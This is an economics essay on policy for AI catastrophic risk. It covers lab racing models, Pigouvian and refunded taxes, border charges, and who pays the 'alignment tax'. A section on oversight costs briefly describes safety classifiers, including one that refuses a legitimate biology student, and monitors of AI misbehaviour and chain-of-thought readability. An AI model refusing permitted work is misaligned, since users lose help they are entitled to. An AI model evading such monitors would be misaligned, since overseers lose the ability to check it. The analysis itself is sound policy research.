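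Suppose a system costs 10 to build and has a 90 percent chance of being safe. If it isn't safe, each player loses 100. A player with no rival would count its own expected loss of 10 and wait until a safe system was worth about 22. Someone who cared about both players would wait until it was worth about 33. With a rival ready to take the whole prize, each player would release as soon as a safe system was worth about 11.

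A Pigouvian tax normally equals the expected harm to others, which here is 10 for the other player. In the race, a tax of 10 raises the release point only from 11 to 22. Reaching 33 takes a tax of 20, because the tax has to replace the player's fear of harm to itself as well as make it count the harm to its rival. Tan calls this the double liability rule.

The doubling occurs because there are only two victims. If a catastrophe would hurt eight billion people, a tax that covers everyone's losses except the lab's already covers almost all of the harm, so adding the lab's share barely raises the tax. Racing therefore makes little difference to the correct tax on an extinction risk, but it removes some of the self-interested caution that would otherwise make up for a low tax.

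Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. In the same example, guaranteeing the loser a third of it also moves the release point to 33, without any tax. An equal split would end the rush. Tan argues that liability alone leaves the contest winner-takes-all, so a player might accept a large penalty to avoid losing. That is a serious concern when the prize is military or political dominance, which a tax office can't easily value.

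Choi, Jeon and Menicucci describe a similar gap in *AI Safety and Competition* (2026). They first consider how much of the harm a single developer should pay for when its customers also get some of the benefit. If a system earns its developer $100 million, gives customers another $300 million of value and would do $800 million of harm if it failed, the developer should be liable for $200 million, a quarter of the harm, because it receives a quarter of the benefit.

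With two developers, the same rule gives them the right incentives as a group. But each can still gain by releasing early to take market share from the other, even though this shift doesn't change their combined profits. Choi and colleagues suggest reducing the advantage of being first, or regulating releases directly if that proves too difficult. They also find that developers sometimes wait too long because each hopes to learn from the other's release, though this happens only when a developer can safely undo its release. A tax on early release would make that delay worse.

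### Separating the harm from the prize

Gan tries to measure how much of labs' haste comes from ignoring harm that falls on others and how much from competing for the prize. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses the best human experts in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their compute to use for capability research.

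Racing labs put 50 percent of their compute into capability research and get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that sets the same share for all three labs, chosen to maximize their joint payoff, allows only 0.06 percent. The period then lasts 69 months, and the risk is about 6 percent.

Gan explains the difference by asking how much danger a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept it. The danger is measured as cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly rate of catastrophe over the whole period. Under the common rule, the labs accept another month if it lowers this total by at least 0.0025, which just makes up for receiving their profits later. A racing lab demands a reduction of about 0.083. Of this, 0.0025 is for the later profits and 0.005 is there because the lab bears only a third of the hazard it creates. The remaining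 0.075 comes from the contest, since a month's delay improves its rivals' chances. (A lab that gets a year ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time instead of a third.)

Gan also calculates what happens when only one of the two distortions is removed. In one case, each lab counts all the losses its research imposes on the other labs but still competes for the prize. In the other, speed no longer affects who wins, but each lab still ignores the others' losses. The table shows the chance of catastrophe in each case. The second column uses a version of the model with a lower risk at full speed, and its two middle figures are calculated from percentages that Gan reports.

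| Case | Risk if full speed carries 75 percent | Risk if full speed carries 25 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Racing labs | 75 | 25 |
| Labs count one another's losses, contest remains | 33 | about 8 |
| No contest, labs ignore one another's losses | 12 | about 10 |
| Common rule | 6 | 4 |

The race and the labs' disregard for part of the hazard amplify each other, so removing either one prevents most of the extra risk. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the hazard gives three times as much relative weight to everything it gains by hurrying, including better odds of winning. The share of the extra risk attributed to the race therefore depends on which of the two is removed first. Averaged over both orders, that share is 65 percent when full speed carries a 75 percent risk and 44 percent when it carries a 25 percent risk.

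These figures describe scenarios and don't estimate real risks. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs use half their compute for capability research and sets the strength of the contest to match, so the model isn't evidence that the real contest is that strong. If the risk at full speed were below about 12 percent, impatience and the neglected harm alone would make labs race at least as fast as Gan assumes. Jones cites survey medians of 5 or 10 percent, which are below that threshold, but they cover AI risk in general rather than the risk from a full-speed takeoff.

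The common rule isn't the best policy for society either, because it maximizes what the labs expect to receive and leaves out both the public's losses from a catastrophe and its gains from better AI.

### What a tax on harm would do to the race

Gan doesn't model a tax, but does model a case in which labs take one another's losses into account. A tax on each lab equal to the harm it does to the other labs would give it the same incentive. This suggests that such a tax would lower the risk from 75 to about 33 percent, though the labs would still compete.

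A real Pigouvian tax would also cover the public's losses, which are far larger. A racing lab's 0.083 is about 33 times the common rule's 0.0025, so if a tax made a catastrophe count for 33 times the lab's own loss, the lab should slow to the common rule's pace even though it still wanted to win. For a lab worth $1 trillion, the tax would have to put the cost of a catastrophe at about $33 trillion, roughly 1 percent of the $3,400 trillion used earlier as the value of all American lives. In the version with a 25 percent risk at full speed, about $7 trillion would be enough.

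On this rough calculation, a tax well below the full rate can outweigh the incentive to race without removing it. This assumes that the government can measure each lab's risk and collect the tax before a catastrophe. Even at the slower pace, with a 6 percent risk, three labs would together owe around $2 trillion, or about two-thirds of their combined value. Such a tax might be no easier to get through a legislature than a rule limiting the labs' speed.

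A charge on speed could directly reduce the incentive to race. In Gan's model, finishing a month earlier improves a lab's odds of winning enough to raise its expected payoff by 2.5 percent. A charge of the same size, $25 billion a month for a $1 trillion lab, would cancel this gain and bring the risk down to about 12 percent. Nobody would have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, but the government would need a reliable measure of progress, which would raise the same disputes as the perplexity proposal. The charge would also fall equally on careful and careless labs that moved at the same speed.

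### Spending safety gains on speed

A subsidy that makes labs do more safety work also makes racing less dangerous, and a lab can respond by racing harder. Similarly, drivers with better brakes may drive faster but still keep some of the safety benefit.

The labs in Gan's model start by putting 5 percent of their compute into safety. If every lab had to put in 10 percent, they would raise capability research from 50 to about 59 percent of compute, and the risk would fall from 75 to 67.5 percent. If every lab had to put in 25 percent, capability research would rise to 75 percent and the risk would fall to 53.6 percent. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the risk would be 4.1 percent.

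The figure for racing labs is probably too pessimistic in one respect. A lab that used 25 percent of its compute for safety and 75 percent for capability research would have none left to serve customers. Labs in Gan's model can do this because the model leaves out income earned during the race, but a real lab needs income to cover its expenses.

Better safety methods have a similar effect. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and labs kept their original speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But labs would speed up, leaving the risk at 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tests, this speedup cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain.

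A subsidy would still be useful after losing a third of its effect. In this model, the larger problem is that labs would still have nearly as strong a reason to hurry. Gan makes the same criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that calls for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

Paying labs to publish could do more, depending on what they publish. If every lab shared its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan finds that they would slow to the common rule's pace. Sharing only safety findings, as ARI's proposed tax credit would require, would not change the race. However, a government would hesitate to pay labs to publish capability research, because foreign rivals and criminals could read it too.

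### When labs might slow down without a tax

Labs that can watch and respond to each other may restrain themselves. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change their development speed at any time while safety knowledge advances steadily. If either firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

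Suppose that two evenly matched firms' profits would grow by 20 percent a year if they raced, and by 10 percent if they moved half as fast so that safety could keep up. Both firms then do better at the slower pace if racing would carry a disaster risk of at least 10 percent a year. Neither gains much by speeding up alone, because the other would start racing too. When the risk is low, the firms always race. At intermediate levels, they may race or keep to the slower pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. When the risk is high enough, they can sustain only the slower pace.

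In Tan's model, by contrast, players race however bad the disaster would be. The results differ because Tan's players make a final decision to release, while Fudenberg and Koh's can slow down, see what the rival does and speed up again. Tan's model seems closer to the last weeks before a decisive breakthrough, and Fudenberg and Koh's to the years before it.

Both a tax and a subsidy could make pacing more likely. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their own lost profits. A tax would make them bear some of society's losses too, which would make pacing easier. Faster safety progress would also help. In the example, if safety advanced at three-quarters of racing speed instead of half, pacing would reduce growth by only 5 points, and a 5 percent risk would be enough to make it worthwhile. A subsidy that produced this progress could therefore slow the race, whereas in Gan's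 model such a subsidy makes labs speed up. But Fudenberg and Koh find that even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out a race.

Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that can hide its progress until release can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This is a reason to make firms reveal their internal systems in return for a subsidy or a lower tax rate, even if the information did not improve the measurement of risk.

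### A tax that foreign rivals don't pay

A town gets cleaner air when it drives out a smoky factory, but a country gets much less protection from driving out an AI lab, because a catastrophe that starts abroad could kill its people too. The country also loses the tax revenue and its ability to inspect the lab.

Suppose a domestic lab and a foreign lab each add 10 chances in a million of a catastrophe. A domestic tax leads the first lab to cut its share to 4, but some of its customers and researchers move to the foreign lab, whose share rises to 13. This shift cancels half of the benefit, because the total falls from 20 to 17 instead of 14. If the foreign lab's share rose above 16, the tax would increase the total risk.

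The domestic lab could also move its computing abroad, as Faivre and Cen warn. A tax based on where a model is trained is easiest to escape this way, since customers rarely care which country's chips produced the model. Moving an entire company, with its staff, owners and government contracts, is harder.

Foreign rivals don't always cancel the effect of one country's restraint. UChicago Harris reports that if a firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too, since they have less to fear from it. A tax set in law might be a more convincing commitment than a company's promise. In Gan's closest calculation, one of three labs cuts its research to the common rule's level. The other two slow from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of what the same rule would achieve if all three labs followed it. If the prize were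 smaller, the rivals could respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

A single country can adopt a subsidy for safety research more easily than a tax, because the subsidy doesn't give labs a reason to leave the country, and foreign labs can use whatever research is made public. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* notes that countries may regulate too little in order to beat their rivals. The same desire to win could turn a safety subsidy into support for a national champion. If the money only made the domestic lab more competitive, a foreign rival might cut corners to catch up.

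A border charge would make foreign developers pay when they sell to customers in the taxing country. The European Union already charges for the carbon emitted in making imported steel and cement. For AI, *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a charge on the use of models, collected at the point of sale. That charge is meant to address AI's economic effects, not catastrophic risk, but a country could collect a risk charge on a foreign lab's sales in the same way. The lab couldn't avoid it by moving its data centres.

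No one seems to have worked out a border charge for catastrophic AI risk, but some of its limits are fairly clear. A foreign lab will pay no more than the market is worth to it. If it earns $5 billion a year from customers in the taxing country, it might pay a $3.4 billion charge but would leave the market rather than pay $34 billion. Like other taxes on sales, the charge also wouldn't apply to systems that a lab used only internally or gave away.

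The government would have to judge the risk of a foreign lab it couldn't inspect. It could start by charging every foreign lab the rate for the most dangerous systems and offer a lower rate to those that let its evaluators in. A careful lab would then have a reason to accept inspection, if it trusted the evaluators not to pass its secrets to competitors. Exports would need to stay taxed, although economists often suggest refunding a carbon tax on exports to keep domestic firms competitive. A dangerous model is no safer when its customers live abroad, so a refund would reward the lab for risk that the taxing country still faces.

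If the few countries with frontier labs adopted the same tax together, labs would have little to gain by moving, and no lab would fall behind by paying. Each government would still be tempted to help its own labs secretly, for example by collecting the tax and returning the money as cheap electricity or defence contracts. An agreement would therefore have to cover what labs paid after all government support. Returning the money would do less damage if the amount returned didn't depend on a lab's risk, because the lab would still save tax by being careful.

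Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, the two governments could sustain a joint tax more easily when they considered the danger high and could see each other's progress. Tan warns that reliable monitoring, which lets a leader slow down while its rival is far behind, also lets the rival see when the leader is about to finish. If the rival expected to lose everything, it might then release an unsafe system first, and a tax would be unlikely to stop it.

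## Who ends up paying the alignment tax?

If a government charged a lab $100 million for the risk of a new model, the lab's owners might not end up $100 million poorer. The lab could raise its prices, and a bank that uses the model could then charge its own customers more. Economists call the final division of such a cost its incidence. The alignment tax (the extra cost, delay or lost performance of a safer AI system) also has an incidence.

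Shareholders bear any cost the lab can't pass on. Those who own shares when investors first learn of the cost lose the most, because the share price falls at once and later buyers pay less. Staff may lose if a less profitable lab cuts pay or jobs, though safety researchers could gain as labs compete for them. Business customers and users face higher prices or worse service, and taxpayers pay for subsidies.

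If labs don't do the safety work, everyone exposed to the danger bears the cost. At $10 million a life, the value used earlier, a model that adds a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone costs each person the equivalent of $10.

### How much of the cost buyers pay

In a competitive market, the division depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to the price. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which sellers expand output when they receive 1 percent more. For a small cost added to each unit:

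buyers' share = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

If the supply elasticity is 3 and the demand elasticity is 1, buyers pay 75 cents of each added dollar of cost and sellers pay 25 cents. On a $100 service, buyers facing a 75-cent price increase purchase 0.75 percent less. Sellers receive 25 cents less, so they offer 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 percent less, which matches the drop in purchases and keeps the market in balance.

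A demand elasticity of 1 is plausible for AI. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. It compares daily price changes among companies offering the same model and finds preliminary elasticities just above 1. Customers can switch between these companies fairly easily, so demand for AI as a whole probably responds less to price, which would put more of the cost on buyers. *State of AI* (2026), which also uses OpenRouter data, finds that overall demand responds little to price, although hobbyists are very sensitive to it.

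The supply elasticity of 3 is only an assumption. When chips are scarce, labs can't expand much whatever the price, and they have little reason to cut back when they earn slightly less. With a supply elasticity of 0.5, buyers would pay only a third of the added cost. Their share would grow over several years as labs became able to build more or fewer data centres.

A lab that adopts an expensive safeguard alone can pass on less of the cost than if every lab had to adopt it, because its customers can go elsewhere. If the demand elasticity for that lab's service were 9, buyers would pay 25 cents of each dollar the safeguard costs, instead of 75. Still, many customers don't just choose the cheapest model. Demirer and colleagues found that open models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90 percent less than closed ones of similar measured intelligence but accounted for less than 30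 percent of use. A surcharge of 1 or 2 percent probably wouldn't drive many customers away.

A monopolist passes exactly half of any added cost per unit on to buyers if demand is a straight line and each unit costs the same to produce. With demand P = a − bQ and a unit cost of c, the most profitable price is (a + c) ÷ 2, so adding $1 to c raises the price by 50 cents.

But the monopolist loses more than the other 50 cents. Suppose it can sell Q units at a price of 20 − Q dollars, and each unit costs $8 to supply. It charges $14, sells 6 units and makes a profit of $36. If oversight adds $1 per unit, it charges $14.50, sells 5.5 units and makes $30.25. Its profit falls by $5.75 and buyers lose about $2.88. Together they lose about $8.63, which is more than the $5.50 spent on oversight because some sales no longer take place. Frontier labs have some power over prices but also have rivals, so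 they fall between the two cases.

Unlike oversight of each use, a safety test before release doesn't raise the cost of serving one more customer. If a lab spends $50 million on the test, its most profitable price stays the same, so its owners pay for the test at first. In the long run, prices have to cover such costs too, or investors will stop financing new models.

### A mandate, a tax and a subsidy

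Suppose that a year of oversight costs the industry $100 million and reduces the expected harm to the public from $400 million to $40 million. Suppose also that buyers bear 75 percent of any cost the labs face, and that higher prices reduce sales too little to matter.

Under a mandate, which requires the oversight, the labs pay $100 million and recover $75 million from buyers. Under a tax equal to the expected harm, they also choose the oversight, because it saves them $360 million in tax. But they still owe $40 million in tax for the remaining risk, which brings their total cost to $140 million. Buyers pay $105 million of that.

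A subsidy that covers the whole cost leaves prices and profits unchanged, but it costs taxpayers more than the $100 million it pays out, because the taxes that fund it discourage some worthwhile activity. For example, a nurse may turn down an extra shift because of income tax, which leaves both the nurse and the hospital worse off and brings the government no revenue. US budget guidance from 1992 put this loss at about 25 cents for each dollar raised. On that estimate, the subsidy costs taxpayers $125 million, while the $40 million from the risk tax saves them $50 million if the government uses it to cut other taxes.

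| Policy ($ million a year) | Buyers | Labs' owners | Taxpayers | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Mandate | 75 | 25 | 0 | 40 | 140 |
| Tax equal to harm | 105 | 35 | −50 | 40 | 130 |
| Full subsidy | 0 | 0 | 125 | 40 | 165 |

The tax has the lowest total, but buyers and owners both do best under the subsidy. The tax's advantage could be smaller than it appears in the table, because more expensive AI services reduce what wages can buy and so discourage work slightly, much as an income tax does.

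The three policies' totals differ by at most $35 million, while having no oversight adds at least $235 million. So if oversight is this effective, spending a year arguing over who should pay for it could cost more than choosing the most expensive policy.

### What oversight costs now

One kind of oversight now takes much less compute. Anthropic uses classifiers, AI systems that check conversations for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model and refused an extra 0.38 percent of users' conversations. A year later, Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reported added compute of about 1 percent.

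*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company reduced the computing cost. The first check reuses numbers the model already computes while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. It sends only the most suspicious exchanges, about 5.5 percent of the total, to a separate classifier that needs more computation. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 percent of queries for refusal. Testers also found serious weaknesses less often than in the earlier version, so the saving didn't come from weaker protection.

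At an overhead of 1 percent, it hardly matters who pays for the compute. But the classifiers can still harm users, such as a biology student who gets no answer to a legitimate question, and that harm never appears in the lab's accounts.

Checking for misbehaviour by the AI itself seems to cost more. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to compute, according to Constantin. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) attributes the company's stronger safeguards to a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and to early evidence that a coming model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

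For a large lab, the difference between a 1 percent and a 20 percent overhead is a lot of money. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs for the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion. At that scale, the lower overhead would cost about $100 million a quarter and the higher about $2 billion. The real costs would be lower because neither overhead would apply to all of a lab's compute.

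A lab can also pay for safety by choosing a model that is easier to monitor. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. But the smaller model uses more compute, and OpenAI calls this a "monitorability tax". A lab that didn't want to pay for the compute could let the smaller model reason for less time, but then users would bear the tax by getting worse answers.

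Published figures for human review are much harder to find, but review can easily cost more than the AI work. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends 15 minutes checking code that an AI agent wrote for $10, the review costs $25 and adds 250 percent to the cost of the code. The customer's own engineers often do this checking, so the customer pays for it directly.

Delay may be the most expensive part of the alignment tax. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safeguards at three stages: during research, during use by the company's staff, and after public release. Any work a lab must finish before moving to the next stage can delay a release. The cost of that delay depends largely on how fast prices are falling.

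### Oversight while AI gets cheaper

The cost of achieving a given score on an AI benchmark falls about 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye (2026) in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of Epoch AI research. They measured this on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In early 2025, for example, scoring 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

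At that rate, the price of AI with an added safety cost soon falls to what it was before the cost was added. For an added cost of x, this takes ln(1 + x) ÷ ln(13) years. A 10 percent cost gives 0.095 ÷ 2.565 = 0.037 years, or about two weeks. Two years after a level of performance first appears, the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year, so the table includes that rate too.

| Added cost | Wait if prices fall 13-fold a year | Wait if prices fall 4.7-fold a year |
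|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.4 days | 2.3 days |
| 10 percent | 14 days | 22 days |
| 20 percent | 26 days | 43 days |
| 100 percent | 99 days | 164 days |

Other estimates of the price decline are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts it at 5- to 10-fold a year, a rate that would offset a 10 percent increase in cost in two to three weeks. Roodman and Bye acknowledge that benchmark questions are an imperfect guide to the price of real work.

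The safeguard still costs money, even if the wait is short. Without it, customers would have had the lower price two weeks earlier and would still be paying less today. A rival without the safeguard also benefits from the general fall in prices, so it keeps its cost advantage. If both labs' costs fall 13-fold, the careful lab's service still costs 10 percent more than its rival's.

Customers' bills don't necessarily fall when models with a given benchmark score get cheaper. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token stayed fairly constant, and they attribute this to demand for better models. A company that spends $1 million a year on AI would still notice a $100,000 surcharge.

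Human review isn't getting cheaper nearly this fast. In the $25 code review example, the AI's work cost $10, so review was 71 percent of the total. If the AI's part fell to 77 cents over the next year, review would be 97 percent. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article similarly expects the "price of trust", which includes retries, automated checks and a person's approval, to fall much more slowly. Businesses will therefore be increasingly tempted to drop the human reviewer. A subsidy for AI-assisted review could become more valuable if it produced a cheaper check that worked as well.

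Falling prices make delay more expensive. The cost of a new level of performance falls by about 66 percent in a quarter, or 30 percent a month. Roodman and Bye suggest that labs may briefly charge a premium until competitors catch up. If prices fall as fast as costs, a lab that waits a month while its rivals release similar models has to sell for about 30 percent less. Its owners bear most of that loss, because customers can buy from the rivals in the meantime. If every lab waits a month, customers bear more of the loss, because they go without the better models.

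Prices may be falling partly because investors accept losses. If so, investors already pay for part of what customers use, and they might pay for oversight too for a while. They couldn't do this indefinitely, so buyers would probably pay a larger share later.

### When businesses buy from a lab

Many people use AI through another business, such as a travel agency with a chatbot. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by Nikita Tsoy (October 2026), models how safety costs and benefits pass between one AI provider and several such businesses that compete with one another. The provider decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates a fee with each business separately. The businesses can add their own safety training before they compete.

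A travel agency loses money or reputation when its chatbot causes an accident, such as by giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. The AI provider can therefore charge the agency more for a safer model, but it may still spend too little on safety because it keeps only part of the value of the improvement.

Suppose ten agencies would each gain $1 million from a safety improvement that costs the provider $6 million. If the provider can collect only half of each agency's gain through its fees, it earns $5 million and doesn't make the improvement. The agencies would be willing to cover the missing $1 million together, but each negotiates with the provider separately.

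Tsoy finds that competition generally makes customers spend more on safety than would maximize their industry's profit. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when a traveller moves from one agency to another.

The policies in the model have these effects:

| Policy | Safety spending | Profits | Public money |
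|---|---|---|---|
| Audits that enforce a strict minimum | Rises | Usually fall | Pays for the audits |
| Fines for accidents | Rises | Fall | None needed |
| Subsidy for safety work | Rises | Rise | Pays for the subsidy |

A minimum safety requirement below what companies already do changes nothing, and one that is too strict can make customers give up AI or drive the provider out of the market. A moderate minimum for the provider can increase the industry's total profit, because it makes the provider carry out improvements that the customers wanted but couldn't arrange. These results assume perfect enforcement. A subsidy works best when it goes to whoever would pay for additional safety. That is the customers if they already do some safety training, and the provider if they don't.

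Tsoy also considers who should be liable for accidents. Suppose an agency pays a provider $100 and expects $10 in accident costs. If a new law makes the provider liable for $4 of those costs, the provider raises its fee to $104. The agency's total cost stays the same, and neither side changes its spending on safety. If the law instead creates new liability, it gives the companies more reason to invest in safety but also makes the service less profitable. Total safety spending can fall if the companies can do little to prevent the accidents.

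The model covers only everyday errors, such as toxic language or bad advice. Its result about shifting liability fits catastrophes especially poorly because it assumes that both sides can pay. If a law moved liability for a $1 trillion disaster from a large lab to a small travel agency, victims would receive far less compensation.

### Who ought to pay

Under the polluter-pays principle, whoever creates a danger should pay to prevent it and compensate those it harms. Faivre and Cen argue that the people who cause AI's harms usually do not suffer them. They give the example of residents near data centres, whose utility bills rise although the residents have no share in the profits. The argument is even stronger for catastrophic risk, which falls on billions of people who own no part of any AI lab and may never use its models.

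One objection to passing on the cost is that customers then pay instead of the polluter. Faivre and Cen also warn that a tax can burden people it wasn't meant for. But customers, unlike the rest of the public, have been buying a service at a price that leaves out part of its cost, so it seems fair to charge them for the rest. This argument is less convincing when they have little choice, as with a patient whose hospital relies on AI. The extra amount people pay also depends on how much they use AI, not on how much they earn. The government could use some of the revenue to compensate poorer households without making risky AI cheaper.

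The argument for making taxpayers contribute is that safety from catastrophe is a public good, because nobody can be excluded from it and protecting one person doesn't leave less protection for others. People commonly share the cost of flood defences for these reasons, often through taxes that take more from the rich. An AI safety subsidy funded the same way could burden poor households less than higher prices for AI services would.

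The comparison with floods fails because labs can profit from the activity that creates the risk. A lab that creates a risk and then asks the public to pay for reducing it is in much the same position as Baumol and Oates's robber. Shared payment is easier to defend when no current developer can fairly bear the cost. For instance, if a failed company has left behind a dangerous model that anyone can download, taxpayers may be the only ones left to pay for defences against it. Shared payment also suits research that protects people from several labs' systems, including foreign ones.

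Neither principle is easy to apply within one country. If US taxpayers spent $1 billion on safety research, it would cost about $3 per American, but about 96 percent of the people protected from a global catastrophe would live elsewhere. A tax on American labs would spread the cost more widely, because foreign customers would pay part of it through higher prices, but the US Treasury would collect all the revenue. In the earlier example of an $80 billion tax that counted every life in the world, $76.6 billion would be for the danger to people in other countries. They would receive none of it unless Congress chose to share it.

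## Can a tax and a subsidy be combined, and when is a direct rule better?

A government could tax AI risk and return all the revenue to the AI industry in proportion to something other than risk, such as each lab's sales. Under this refunded charge, labs that are safer than average get back more than they pay. Riskier labs in effect subsidize them, and taxpayers pay almost nothing.

### Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides

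In 1992, Sweden introduced a refunded charge on nitrogen oxides, gases from burning fuel that contribute to smog and acid rain. Power stations, factories and waste incinerators with large boilers paid 40 kronor (roughly €4) for each kilogram they emitted, and the rate rose to 50 kronor in 2008. The government keeps less than 1 percent of the money for administration. It returns the rest to the same plants in proportion to the useful energy they produce, so a plant with average emissions per unit of energy breaks even.

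Emissions per unit of energy fell by about 40 percent during the 1990s and had fallen by roughly half by 2007. The charge may not explain the whole drop, because many plants also had to meet limits in their operating permits. Total emissions fell much less, since the plants in the scheme produced more energy and smaller plants joined it in the late 1990s.

The refund probably helped Sweden set such a high rate, because plant owners could expect to get much of the money back and owners of clean plants could expect to profit. In the 1990s, France taxed the same pollutant at about one-hundredth of the Swedish rate and spent most of the revenue on grants for pollution control.

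Sweden also gets plants to measure their emissions by charging any plant without approved measuring equipment as if its emissions were very high. Most owners therefore prefer to install the equipment. An AI law could similarly assign a high risk score to any lab that refused to let evaluators in.

### A refunded charge for AI labs

Suppose three AI labs have equal sales and risk scores of 10, 20 and 30. The government charges them $10 million per point, collects $600 million and gives each lab $200 million back.

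| Lab | Risk score | Charge | Refund | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | 10 | $100 million | $200 million | Gains $100 million |
| Middle | 20 | $200 million | $200 million | Breaks even |
| Riskiest | 30 | $300 million | $200 million | Pays $100 million |

The industry as a whole pays nothing, but every lab still has a reason to lower its score. The safest lab also has a reason to support the law, which it wouldn't have under an ordinary tax of $100 million.

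Some measurement errors cancel out. If evaluators scored every lab 5 points too high, each would pay an extra $50 million and get the same amount back. So the government needs to know how the labs compare more than how dangerous they are. But if only one lab's score were 3 points too high, that lab would pay an extra $30 million and get only $10 million back.

Having so few labs creates two problems that Sweden, with hundreds of plants, could mostly ignore. The first is that each lab has less incentive to lower its score. A lab that lowers its score by a point saves $10 million, but the fund shrinks by the same amount and the lab loses a third of that in refunds, so it gains only $6.7 million. The government could correct this by charging $15 million a point.

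Under a refunded charge, a lab also loses money by helping its rivals become safer. If the safest lab taught the riskiest one how to cut its score from 30 to 20, the fund would shrink to $500 million and the safest lab's refund would fall by about $33 million. An ordinary tax doesn't penalize sharing in this way. Since much of the value of safety research comes from other labs using it, a refunded charge would work better if labs were also paid to publish their safety methods.

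### What the refund gives up

A refund also makes AI work cheaper than it would be under an ordinary tax. In the earlier example of a developer choosing how much oversight to buy for each unit of AI work, the tax led it to buy 3 units and left it paying a charge of 3 for the remaining harm. If many competing developers got that money back in proportion to their sales, they would buy the same amount of oversight, but the price would be 12.5 instead of 15.5, and buyers would take 7.5 units of work instead of 4.5.

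Under the refunded charge, total harm would be 22.5, compared with 13.5 under the ordinary tax and 144 with no policy. Net social value would be about 5.6, compared with about 10.1 under the tax and −72 with no policy. The refunded charge achieves about 95 percent of the tax's gain in net social value, because most of that gain comes from better oversight and only a little from doing less AI work.

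The refund does much worse when oversight is less effective. In the second version of that example, buyers valued the service less and oversight worked only a third as well. An ordinary tax equal to the harm would end the work, since nobody would pay a price that included it, and net value would rise from −40 to zero. With a refund, buyers would still buy 3.5 units and harm would fall only from 48 to 38.5. Net value would rise by about 8, to −32, which is a fifth of the gain from the tax.

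A refunded charge is therefore a good way to spread safety methods that already work, but it does little to slow down an industry that is still looking for them. For example, three labs that each scored 300 would each pay $3 billion and get $3 billion back, so none would bear a net cost.

The government could keep part of the money to discourage AI activity a little more. If it kept a third of the $600 million in the three-lab example, the safest lab would still gain about $33 million, and the other two would pay about $67 million and $167 million. That would leave $200 million for safety research.

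### Taxing chips to fund safety research

A simpler way to raise research money is to tax chips. Jones raises the possibility at the end of *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, as Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Even a 1 percent tax on Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 would have raised about $89 million, several times the £15 million that the UK's Alignment Project started with.

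Like other flat charges, a chip tax gives a lab no reason to be more careful, so the argument for it depends mainly on how the revenue is spent. The revenue could fund public research on safety methods that every lab can use, and the companies that create the risk would pay for that research instead of taxpayers in general.

Safety research also needs compute, which may have to come from other uses. Gan asks whether a lab should take the extra compute from serving customers or from capability research. The model uses the same kind of takeoff period as Gan's work on racing, but has a single lab and a regulator. At full speed, the lab puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety and 45 percent into serving customers.

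Taking compute from customers doesn't delay new models, but it gives customers less service. Taking it from capability research slows the lab down, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of ability. But the lab then spends longer at each dangerous level, and customers wait longer for the finished system.

In this model, the best source of compute depends on whether the research chips can serve customers once capability research ends. If they all can, the customers' share rises from 45 to 95 percent, so finishing the research early is very valuable and customers should give up the compute. If the chips suit only training, the customers' share stays at 45 percent, so a delay does customers little harm and capability research should contribute as well. The answer changes at a later customer share of 63.5 percent.

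That threshold assumes that capability research starts with half the compute. Gan cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of the lab's compute spending. If capability research uses most of the rest, slowing that research is the cheaper source even if customers could use every chip this frees. This is a reason to tax compute for capability research more heavily than compute for customers, if inspectors can tell the two apart.

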